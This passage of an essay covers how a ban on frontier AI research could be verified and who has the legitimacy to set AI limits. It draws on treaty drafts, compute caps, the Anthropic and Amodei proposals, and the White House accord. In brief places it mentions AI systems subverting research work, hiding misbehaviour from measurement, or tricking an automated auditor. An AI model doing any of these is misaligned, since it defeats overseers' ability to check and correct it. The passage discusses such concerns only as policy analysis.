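Under the treaty, each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, whose own governments could observe, and would place auditors inside high-risk organisations. They would also track where people with relevant experience work. *Article IX* of the earlier draft, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, would have tracked their "whereabouts" too. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and asylum for themselves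 and their families.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could support such a ban. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective against secret projects. Rewards for whistleblowers could help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known companies, Scher prefers automated checks, such as an AI system that reads all their code and reports only suspected violations. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company had shown the system everything and that nobody had tricked it.

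Another measure is to inspect the code used to train models on large clusters, where a new method is most valuable. A team might invent a method on a few hidden chips, but to train a large model with it, the team would need a large, monitored cluster and would have to submit its training code. Inspectors would compare the code with methods known before the ban, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. These inspections would make the invention much less useful to anyone without a large secret data centre, though they wouldn't prevent it.

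Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem. He considers eight H100s "effectively undetectable", and hidden chips could run both experiments and AI systems that do research. The treaty would allow short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention a country has no right to refuse, though nobody has ever requested such an inspection. MIRI's version is weaker as written, because it requires consensus on an executive council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

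### How many people can advance the frontier

The best argument that a ban could work is that few people can do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate, based partly on the author lists of major models, that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and say that probably only hundreds are critical. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget. A foreign intelligence agency might well notice if dozens of these researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

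A ban would also deter many people whom inspectors would never catch. Most researchers want a legal job and a salary, and investors don't want to fund a crime. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether people believe governments would enforce the ban.

However, the small numbers count only the people who can run today's largest projects, and those projects are already the easiest to see. Many more people might have an important idea. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a project on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

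Much of this research is also dual-use, with both harmless and dangerous applications. A more efficient training method would help a hospital build a diagnostic model and help a frontier developer build a more powerful general one. Safety research has the same problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety work and then helped make ChatGPT a successful product. A ban broad enough to stop all useful methods would also stop some safety work. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out that restraint is supposed to give safety research more time, so it has to let that research continue.

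Researchers could also move to countries that don't cooperate, as Barnett notes in his later paper on how governments could lose control. Secret state programmes are even harder to regulate. A government that won't let foreign inspectors into a classified laboratory can't prove that no AI research happens there, even if none does.

Whether governments would cheat depends on what they believe. Carlsmith imagines two countries that each think extinction has a 50% chance if they build superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too. But if it expects the rival to hold back, racing would raise its own risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so it may prefer to hold back as well. Verification would then mainly have to reassure countries that already want to comply, which is easier than restraining countries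 that don't. However, a leader who dismisses the risk would not have this reason to comply.

Even if enforcement worked perfectly, people could still object that regulating research restricts scientific freedom. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule was constitutional. AI research is far more widespread than bomb design. Scher warns that governments could use powers to restrict AI research for political repression or to suppress legitimate work.

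Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a strong argument if superintelligence is near. If it isn't, governments would be interviewing scientists and monitoring their jobs for decades to prevent a danger that wasn't close. Better inspection would not settle who may decide that a line of research is too dangerous, because that is a question of legitimacy.

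### Two precedents for judging purpose

Governments already control other research that can be used to heal or to kill. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a test of purpose with three lists of named chemicals, called schedules, each with its own rules. The strictest list includes the nerve agents sarin and VX. A country may make the chemicals on this list only for purposes such as medicine, research and protection, and may hold at most one tonne of them in total. The loosest list includes phosgene, a First World War weapon that factories now use to make plastics.

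The test of purpose, known as the general purpose criterion, covers everything else. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the lists and is legal at a waterworks, but it counts as a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a barrel bomb. Using a Novichok nerve agent as a weapon was already illegal when somebody did so in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, although member states added these agents to the strictest list only afterwards.

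AI research restrictions could copy the lists fairly easily, and MIRI's approved methods are a start. The criterion is harder to copy because it relies on quantity as evidence of intent. A small waterworks with enough chlorine for a city would raise suspicion, but a training method has no quantity, and its inventor may intend only to make models cheaper. The same gain in training efficiency also serves both permitted and forbidden purposes, whereas with nerve gas those purposes are different.

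American oversight of research on dangerous pathogens focuses more on results. Laboratories must register before holding listed pathogens, whoever funds the work, and violations can be crimes. Since 2014 the government has also restricted its own funding for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous. It first paused the funding, then from 2017 reviewed proposals that could reasonably be expected to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Reviewers consider what an experiment is likely to produce, because even a well-meaning scientist can create a dangerous virus.

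This is a better model for AI, where most of the researchers are also well-meaning. But it requires somebody to predict an experiment's result, and such predictions have failed before. In 2011 two teams with American funding made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The most serious review came after the experiments, when the papers were ready to publish. An advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012.

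Funding rules also bind only people who need the funding. Many biologists depend on public grants, but frontier AI companies pay for their own research. So a government that copied the pathogen policy would have the most influence over universities, whose researchers have the fewest chips.

### When AI systems do the research

All these measures assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This means Claude does most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. OpenAI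 publishes similar metrics, including how often its AI agents succeed at research tasks and how often people have to step in.

These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share of code is also a poor measure of research, since a person may still choose every experiment. In an outside review of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, METR (2026) found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

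Standard tests don't settle the matter either. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in one test in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most such tests cover software engineering, not the choice of what to study. They suggest that companies measure how researchers spend their time, how much of the budget goes to computing rather than people, and how often AI systems subvert the work. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

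Chan and colleagues also propose comparing how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Progress in efficient training is easy to measure, because a method either cuts the compute needed or doesn't. Safety is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. AI systems may therefore automate efficiency research first. The direction of research could then shift without anyone deciding to shift it, and a rule about researchers' choices would not address the cause.

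Restrictions on researchers become less useful as AI takes over their work. There are fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers, and tracking scientists' jobs doesn't reveal what copies of a model are doing. A secret project would no longer have to recruit any of the 150 people Luan had in mind. Scher notes that once AI can do most of the research, a project needs only compute, though it would also need a capable model, which it could steal or, if the weights were open, download.

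AI systems that do research are in some ways easier to monitor than human researchers, because they can leave complete logs and watching them around the clock raises far fewer objections. A regulator could require a known company to scan its models' work for forbidden research, much as providers already scan for help with biological weapons. But this is a control on inference, so it has the weaknesses described earlier and doesn't cover hidden chips. Scher also considers keeping models bad at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. That would sacrifice one of the most profitable uses of AI, and nobody can yet prove an upper limit on what a model can do.

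Human supervision is also decreasing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Bodkin and colleagues propose a check on this. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the responsible team to explain it without help from AI, rather like a thesis defence. At least one person would need to understand each part of its design thoroughly, though nobody would have to explain the model's inner workings beyond what the field knows. A team that failed would have to pause work on that piece, and on any release that depended on it, until it passed.

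Such an audit is fairly enforceable inside a company that admits auditors, since a breach has a definite consequence and the auditors don't have to predict where the research will lead. It would also add a stopping point that Anthropic's and OpenAI's current measures lack, since neither company has set a level of automation that would trigger a limit. But the audit tests a team's understanding rather than the direction of its research, so a team that perfectly understood a dangerous shortcut would pass.

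### Funding, public compute and publication

A government can fund a better line of research even if it can't compel anyone to pursue it. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. The jobs were voluntary, but a salary gave the scientists less reason to sell their knowledge abroad. Scher and colleagues cite the center as a model for supporting researchers who would lose their work under a ban.

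AI researchers are harder to attract with grants because companies pay them so well. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That is roughly $20 million, or 0.2% of the $10 billion that a company would have to spend on AI to reach the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. Such a fund can still help academics and small groups, who might otherwise be unable to do the work.

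Public compute could help the same people. The US government's National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers access to computing they could not afford. A public programme can reserve chips for safety projects, check the logs and end a grant if a researcher uses the chips for something else. Barnett's results suggest that even modest grants could be useful, as a single eight-chip server was enough for about half of the innovations he studied. Because this work can need so little hardware, a researcher who learned new techniques on public chips could also continue efficiency research elsewhere.

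Companies can also promise to support safety research. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligence, and less than a year later it disbanded the team. A binding quota would be more reliable than a promise. Auditors could verify the amount but would have more trouble deciding which projects count, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better makes it both safer and more useful as a product.

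Publication norms affect how fast a method spreads. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering that ruled out some experiments they considered too dangerous. AI researchers could similarly agree not to publish methods that make frontier training much cheaper. Many companies already keep such methods secret for commercial reasons. But Barnett notes that frontier developers still publish research on training across many sites, which could undermine compute limits.

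Secrecy hinders outside safety researchers, who need to know how models work. It also only delays the spread of a method, since another team may find it independently, and it doesn't stop the company that invented the method from using it. A journal or conference can refuse a paper, but its authors can still post it online the same day.

### Choosing efficiency over safety research

In the sixth test decision, a research team pursues a more efficient learning method rather than safety research. No AI law now in force forbids this. Under MIRI's treaty it could be a crime, and auditors would have a fair chance of discovering it inside a large, declared company. They would have little chance if a few people used a single server in a country that didn't cooperate.

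A compute cap affects the decision only indirectly, by limiting the compute available for research. The team could probably invent the method under a cap, but might not be able to show that it works for frontier models. This limitation would matter more if experiments kept growing, as Barnett projects, and less if researchers learned to manage with fewer chips.

Grants and free computing might persuade the team to choose safety research, particularly if it works at a university, but no control could force it to. Researchers barred by law from efficiency work might take up robotics or leave the field.

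## Who has the right to set the limits

An authority that forbids a line of research or caps a training run needs legitimacy, which is the right to set limits for others, as well as the power to enforce them. Suppose a rich resident installs an accurate speed camera on a public road and publishes the name of anyone who drives faster than 50. Even if drivers slow down, accidents fall and most of the neighbours are pleased, the resident had no right to set a limit for everyone else.

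Legitimacy is different from legality, effectiveness and public approval, though it is easily confused with them. A decision is legal if it follows the rules of a legal system, but those rules may be unjust. Apartheid was valid under South African law, though the government that imposed it denied most of the population the vote. A decision is effective if people comply with it, and an occupying army can usually force them to. Public approval is closer to legitimacy, since a government that most people reject has trouble claiming a right to rule them. But a majority can approve of punishing someone without a trial, or resent a ruling that a judge had the right to make.

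### Where the right could come from

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that a person or institution normally has authority over others if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by judging for themselves. A patient who wants to avoid dangerous combinations of drugs, for example, will usually do better by listening to a pharmacist. AI developers likewise have good reason not to endanger the public, and an agency that sees every company's incident reports might judge the danger better than any one company can. This gives experts a real but limited claim to authority, because knowing how likely an accident is doesn't tell them how much risk other people should bear.

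The political scientist Fritz Scharpf separates two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from people's participation in a decision, usually through elections. Output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. A central bank has little input legitimacy, so it depends heavily on output legitimacy. An AI regulator could try to rely on its results too, but they would be unusually hard to see, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the regulator prevented one or none was coming.

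No world electorate exists, so Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a separate standard for international bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). Such a body needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also avoid serious injustice, do more good than the feasible alternatives, keep to its own stated aims, and give outsiders enough information to challenge it.

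In *Power and AI* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks three things about any new power: what people use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. The resident with the camera has a good purpose and could apply the limit openly and consistently, but is still the wrong person to set it.

### Why enforcement cannot justify a limit

These accounts disagree about a good deal, but they all support a simple argument about AI controls:

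1. Every control enforces a limit that someone chose.
2. Choosing a limit means deciding how much risk is acceptable, to whom, and for what benefit.
3. No measurement can settle that decision.
4. Therefore, enforcing a limit successfully doesn't show that anyone had the right to choose it.

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) proposes a design in which an AI agent can act only through a checkpoint, and claims a mathematical guarantee that no action gets around it. But he accepts that the guarantee covers only enforcement, so the system will carry out even a bad policy perfectly.

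The third premise is the most open to attack, because regulators often calculate safety limits. But not every part of a limit can be calculated. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the wider good. Engineers can estimate whether a factory meets either limit, but they could not have discovered by measurement that these members of the public deserve ten times as much protection as workers.

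If researchers proved that a class of models was harmless, most of the disagreement about limiting it would disappear. But in the hard cases, the danger is uncertain and the benefit is large, so better evidence may narrow the dispute without ending it.

### The judgement inside a threshold

A compute threshold looks more technical than a limit on deaths because legislators state it in operations. Imagine that a regulator could estimate *p*, the chance that a training run of a given size leads to disaster. If *B* is the benefit of allowing the run and *L* is the loss from a disaster, a simple rule is to forbid the run when

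p × L > B

which is the same as forbidding it when *p* is greater than *B* ÷ *L*. Two regulators might agree that *p* is one in 100,000. One thinks a disaster would be 10,000 times as bad as the run is good, and allows it, because the risk is below one in 10,000. The other also counts future generations who would never exist, puts the loss at a million times the benefit, and forbids it. A more precise estimate of *p* wouldn't settle their disagreement unless it moved above one in 10,000 or below one in a million.

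The rule also adds everyone's gains and losses together, which hides who gains and who loses. A company might collect much of the benefit while people who have never used its products share the loss. But delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. A limit that postponed such a cure would impose a risk on patients, so a government is choosing who bears which risk whether it sets a strict limit or none.

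MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations reflects a judgement of this kind. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because they think a cap set too high would do enormous harm. Much of the thousandfold gap between their cap and Aguirre's probably comes from how they and Aguirre weigh the risk of setting a cap too high against the risk of setting it too low.

None of this makes a threshold illegitimate, because an elected body can choose the aim and leave the number to officials. If the European Commission changes the threshold in the AI Act, either the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change by objecting within three months. Voters can therefore hold somebody responsible for the number, though only indirectly.

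### A developer that revises its own limit

Companies have set many of the limits on frontier AI themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the 2023 pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

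The change was legal, since the pledge was voluntary, and there is a respectable argument for it. If one careful company pauses while its rivals continue, the public may face nearly the same danger from less careful rivals' models. In Scharpf's terms, the old pledge might have produced little output. But by the same reasoning, a company with close rivals might never have to pause, however dangerous its models became, and the company itself would judge how close its rivals were.

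Financial pressure makes that judgement harder to trust. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic was preparing to raise more than $100 billion from public investors and had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. A pause could therefore leave the company paying for idle machines. The article notes that the draft prospectus warns investors of catastrophic risks, while the public bears them "without ever having been asked."

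Raz's test, which requires authority to serve the people under it, gives a mixed result for Anthropic. Anthropic knows more about its own models than officials do, so people might make fewer factual mistakes by trusting it. But a company that loses money by pausing has a reason to judge in its own favour.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has conceded part of the objection. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) quotes an interview in which a CBS journalist asked who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei answered, "No one," and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and people were making these decisions.

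Anthropic has also consulted the public, working with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to bring together about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* calls this little more than market research, since the company decides what to do with the answers and doesn't ask whether it should build the technology at all. This criticism undervalues what a company can learn from such an exercise, but it is right that the company still makes the decision.

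### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 essay argues that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
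2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with other countries, including China.

He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators.

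Much of the criticism concerned who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race whose speed Amodei wants to influence. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos asks how companies would select the evaluators, and whether an industry-controlled body should make decisions that affect all of humanity.

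The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that the leading companies would form a cartel, with rules that only rich incumbents could afford to follow. Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing on how fast to improve their products, and Amodei has asked for exemptions. The article also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. With that much income at stake, Accenture may hesitate to publish a report that damages Anthropic.

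These objections don't show that a slower pace would be less safe, because a self-interested person can still be right. Amodei also doesn't want companies to decide alone. The American Conservative quotes his view that regulating every American frontier company would be the most effective method, and his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation. The critics' objections apply more strongly to the voluntary steps that would come first.

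Two governments have also responded. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. An elected president has a better claim to refuse a slowdown than a chief executive has to impose one on other companies. But people other than his voters are also at risk, and Congress can overrule him by passing a law, though overriding a veto would take large majorities.

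### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It asks each company for four layers of protection:

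- controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves."

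According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". A constitution normally sets out who may decide and how other people can challenge or replace them, but the accord doesn't do this for the public. It is also unclear whom the companies are morally bound to. The person who receives a promise can usually release the one who made it, so if the companies made their promise to the president, he could release them even though other people would bear the risk.

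The accord allows for its measures to become law later. Legislators could then debate them in public and decide what an auditor must examine. Until then, the companies still choose their own limits, although an elected official has endorsed them.

### A council of two governments

Governments might be able to enforce much of MIRI's proposed treaty, but most of the people it binds would have little say in it. The United States and China, as the first members of the treaty's executive council, could each block any major decision, including inspections, and could veto the treaty's technical agency.

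Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for this design: the two countries lead in AI, no agreement would work without them, and a small council can adapt quickly. They expect the council to expand and nearly all other states to join, some because they come to share the concern and others in return for security or access to AI infrastructure. The coalition could sanction states that stayed outside the treaty, and those states would lose access to chips that could lead to superintelligence.

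About four in five people live outside the United States and China, and Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out. The council would therefore do badly on Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of democratic consent. A state that signed to avoid sanctions would have given only weak consent. The draft compares its council to the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 member states.

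The case for the treaty is much stronger when its benefits are compared with those of the present arrangement. People in Brazil or Nigeria never agreed to let American and Chinese companies build superintelligence either. Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who builds it would threaten everyone. If so, no country could claim to be deciding only for itself, just as a householder who fills a cellar with explosives can't claim the neighbours should have no say.

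That defence depends on the danger being real, which many governments would dispute. It also justifies only what is needed to remove the danger. It would not by itself entitle two countries to decide who may enjoy the benefits of supervised AI, or to keep the restrictions after the danger had passed. Either country could block loosening the restrictions, so a rule that began as an emergency measure could last as long as the treaty did.

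Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a strong record of alignment research and a consensus that its methods work. The 2025 public statement they cite calls for a ban on superintelligence and for "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds it, but their own conditions don't include this buy-in. The treaty would be easier to justify if it required public support, gave other regions seats on the council, and expired unless its members renewed it.

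### Control over who may compute

The tools that make a compute cap enforceable would also let whoever holds them decide who may use advanced AI. A government could use its power to disconnect dangerous laboratories against a university that criticises it. Scher and colleagues still think superintelligence would be the greater danger to freedom, but they propose shared control by several governments, narrow powers, and transparency to guard against such abuse.

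Shared control stops one government from acting alone, but it works poorly if the governments share an interest in keeping others out. Narrow powers help if an independent court can enforce their limits, which would be difficult in China and often in national security cases in the United States. Transparency conflicts with the secrecy that companies and armies will demand. The draft would require inspectors to log their access to training data and forbid them to take storage devices away, but these rules mainly protect the owner's secrets and would do less for a researcher who lost a job because of a political grudge.

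Amodei shares part of this worry. Obsolete quotes him as saying that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and that some form of joint governance by elected governments might be better. Joint governance would make abuse by one country less likely, but it would also slow decisions.

### Leaving it to markets or private bodies

Some people would rather avoid a central authority altogether. Townhall argues that a society that voted on every invention would stop inventing, because fear outweighs other feelings, and that customers already vote through the market. Leaving the decision to customers works reasonably well when the buyer takes most of the risk, but it works badly for a catastrophe, which can also harm people who refused to buy the product.

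Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a single AI regulator would become a chokepoint. The argument draws on public choice economics, which studies officials and lobbyists as people with their own interests. AI developers might influence the regulator, and so might doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies that AI threatens to replace. Agencies also adopt new technology slowly and may lack money. Ball reports that the American office that enforces chip export controls is underfunded and uses outdated computer systems, despite bipartisan support.

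Ball instead proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that choose to join. As under California's SB 813, certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits, in this case over customers' misuse of their models. If one body's methods worked badly, others would still be available.

Competition could produce better inspectors, but it gives them only limited legitimacy. The developer chooses the body that inspects it, and if a customer uses the model to harm a third party, that person could lose the right to sue without having agreed to anything. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against inspectors competing to offer the weakest standard. He also says that weighing one group's interests against society's is political work that belongs to legislatures. On that view, private bodies could decide how to check compliance with a limit,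 but legislators would still have to decide how much risk the limit allows.

Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Just over half wanted the government to make rules for AI companies, and about as many wanted companies to write shared rules. Only 16% thought each company should make its own. Respondents could support more than one arrangement, so the survey is stronger evidence against letting companies decide alone than for any particular regulator.

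Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That gives the new Congress some claim to act. But a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use hasn't endorsed a compute cap, and the poll as reported doesn't show who voters thought should set the limits.

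### Enforcing the procedure

Much of what makes a decision legitimate is itself enforceable, which is the best reply to the argument that enforcement can't supply legitimacy. Although law can't make a minister weigh lives wisely, it can require the minister to publish the decision, give reasons and face a court.

In 1983 the US Supreme Court set aside the government's repeal of a rule that cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The regulator had not adequately explained why it rejected the option of requiring airbags. The court left the regulator to decide how much safety to require, but made it reconsider the repeal, and in 1984 the regulator brought back a version of the requirement.

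Procedures can also address a pure conflict of values. Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to spend several weekends hearing evidence about its constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended change, parliament held a referendum, and in 2018 voters repealed the ban by 66% to 34%. People who voted against repeal still thought the result was wrong, but they had taken part in the decision.

California's SB 53 requires a large AI developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's pause pledge had been part of a framework under that law, the company could still have dropped it but would have been legally required to explain why. A company might avoid that duty by keeping such promises in a separate voluntary document.

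The trouble is that people can follow a procedure without letting it affect their decision:

| Requirement | What an outsider can check | How someone could comply emptily |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The document is available | Leave out anything informative |
| Reasons | The document answers the main objections | Decide first and write the reasons later |
| Hearing | Opponents had a chance to speak | Ignore what they said |
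| Independent review | The reviewer has no financial tie to the company | Choose a reviewer with known sympathies |
| Election | The count was fair | Campaign on other subjects |
| Appeal | A court can reverse the decision | Delay the case until the model is finished |

Fake comments can undermine public consultations. When the US communications regulator invited comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. AI systems would now make such comments easier to write and harder to detect.

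The objection shows that procedure isn't enough, but procedure still has value. A journalist or a later court can try to disprove a false reason on the record, but has very little to work with if no reasons were given. Procedures also work better in combination, because it is harder for a company to choose a friendly reviewer, judge and electorate than a friendly reviewer alone.

Timing is a more serious problem for catastrophic risks. Elections and appeals usually correct mistakes after people have seen the results. If a mistake might be irreversible, hearings and votes have to come before the training run or release, so developers have to wait when they feel the most pressure to hurry.

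### Accepting a chance of catastrophe for everyone

In the seventh test decision, somebody accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe on the public's behalf. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected toll is about eight million deaths. Each person's risk would be ten times the yearly limit the British regulator suggests for risks imposed on the public, and nobody could avoid it by changing jobs or moving house. The expected toll also understates the loss, because nobody would survive to rebuild.

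Nobody could get everyone's consent, and requiring it would give each of eight billion people a veto. It would also forbid most power stations and aircraft. Some institution has to decide for people who disagree, and a company that profits from going ahead has one of the weakest claims to do so. A national legislature has a better claim to decide for its own citizens, but even a fair vote in one country would exclude everyone else.

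A law could cap the chance of things going very badly with AI at one in a thousand, but inspectors couldn't enforce that limit because no test can show which estimate of the risk is right. Common Dreams reports that Amodei has put the chance at 25%, while others think the danger is remote.

Developers and governments can change the probability of an AI disaster, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Whoever decides should therefore also ask what it would cost to reduce the risk to one in ten thousand, and who would pay. The developer probably both knows the most about that cost and has the strongest reason to exaggerate it.

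A legislature could require a developer to disclose its estimate of a training run's risk and the cost of reducing that risk, and forbid the run until a public body had heard objections, published its reasons and voted. If the developer started early, a court could punish the breach. But if the body followed every step and approved the run for a bad reason, an inspector would have no breach to record. Opponents would have to persuade the body to reverse its decision, or get its members replaced, before the run began.
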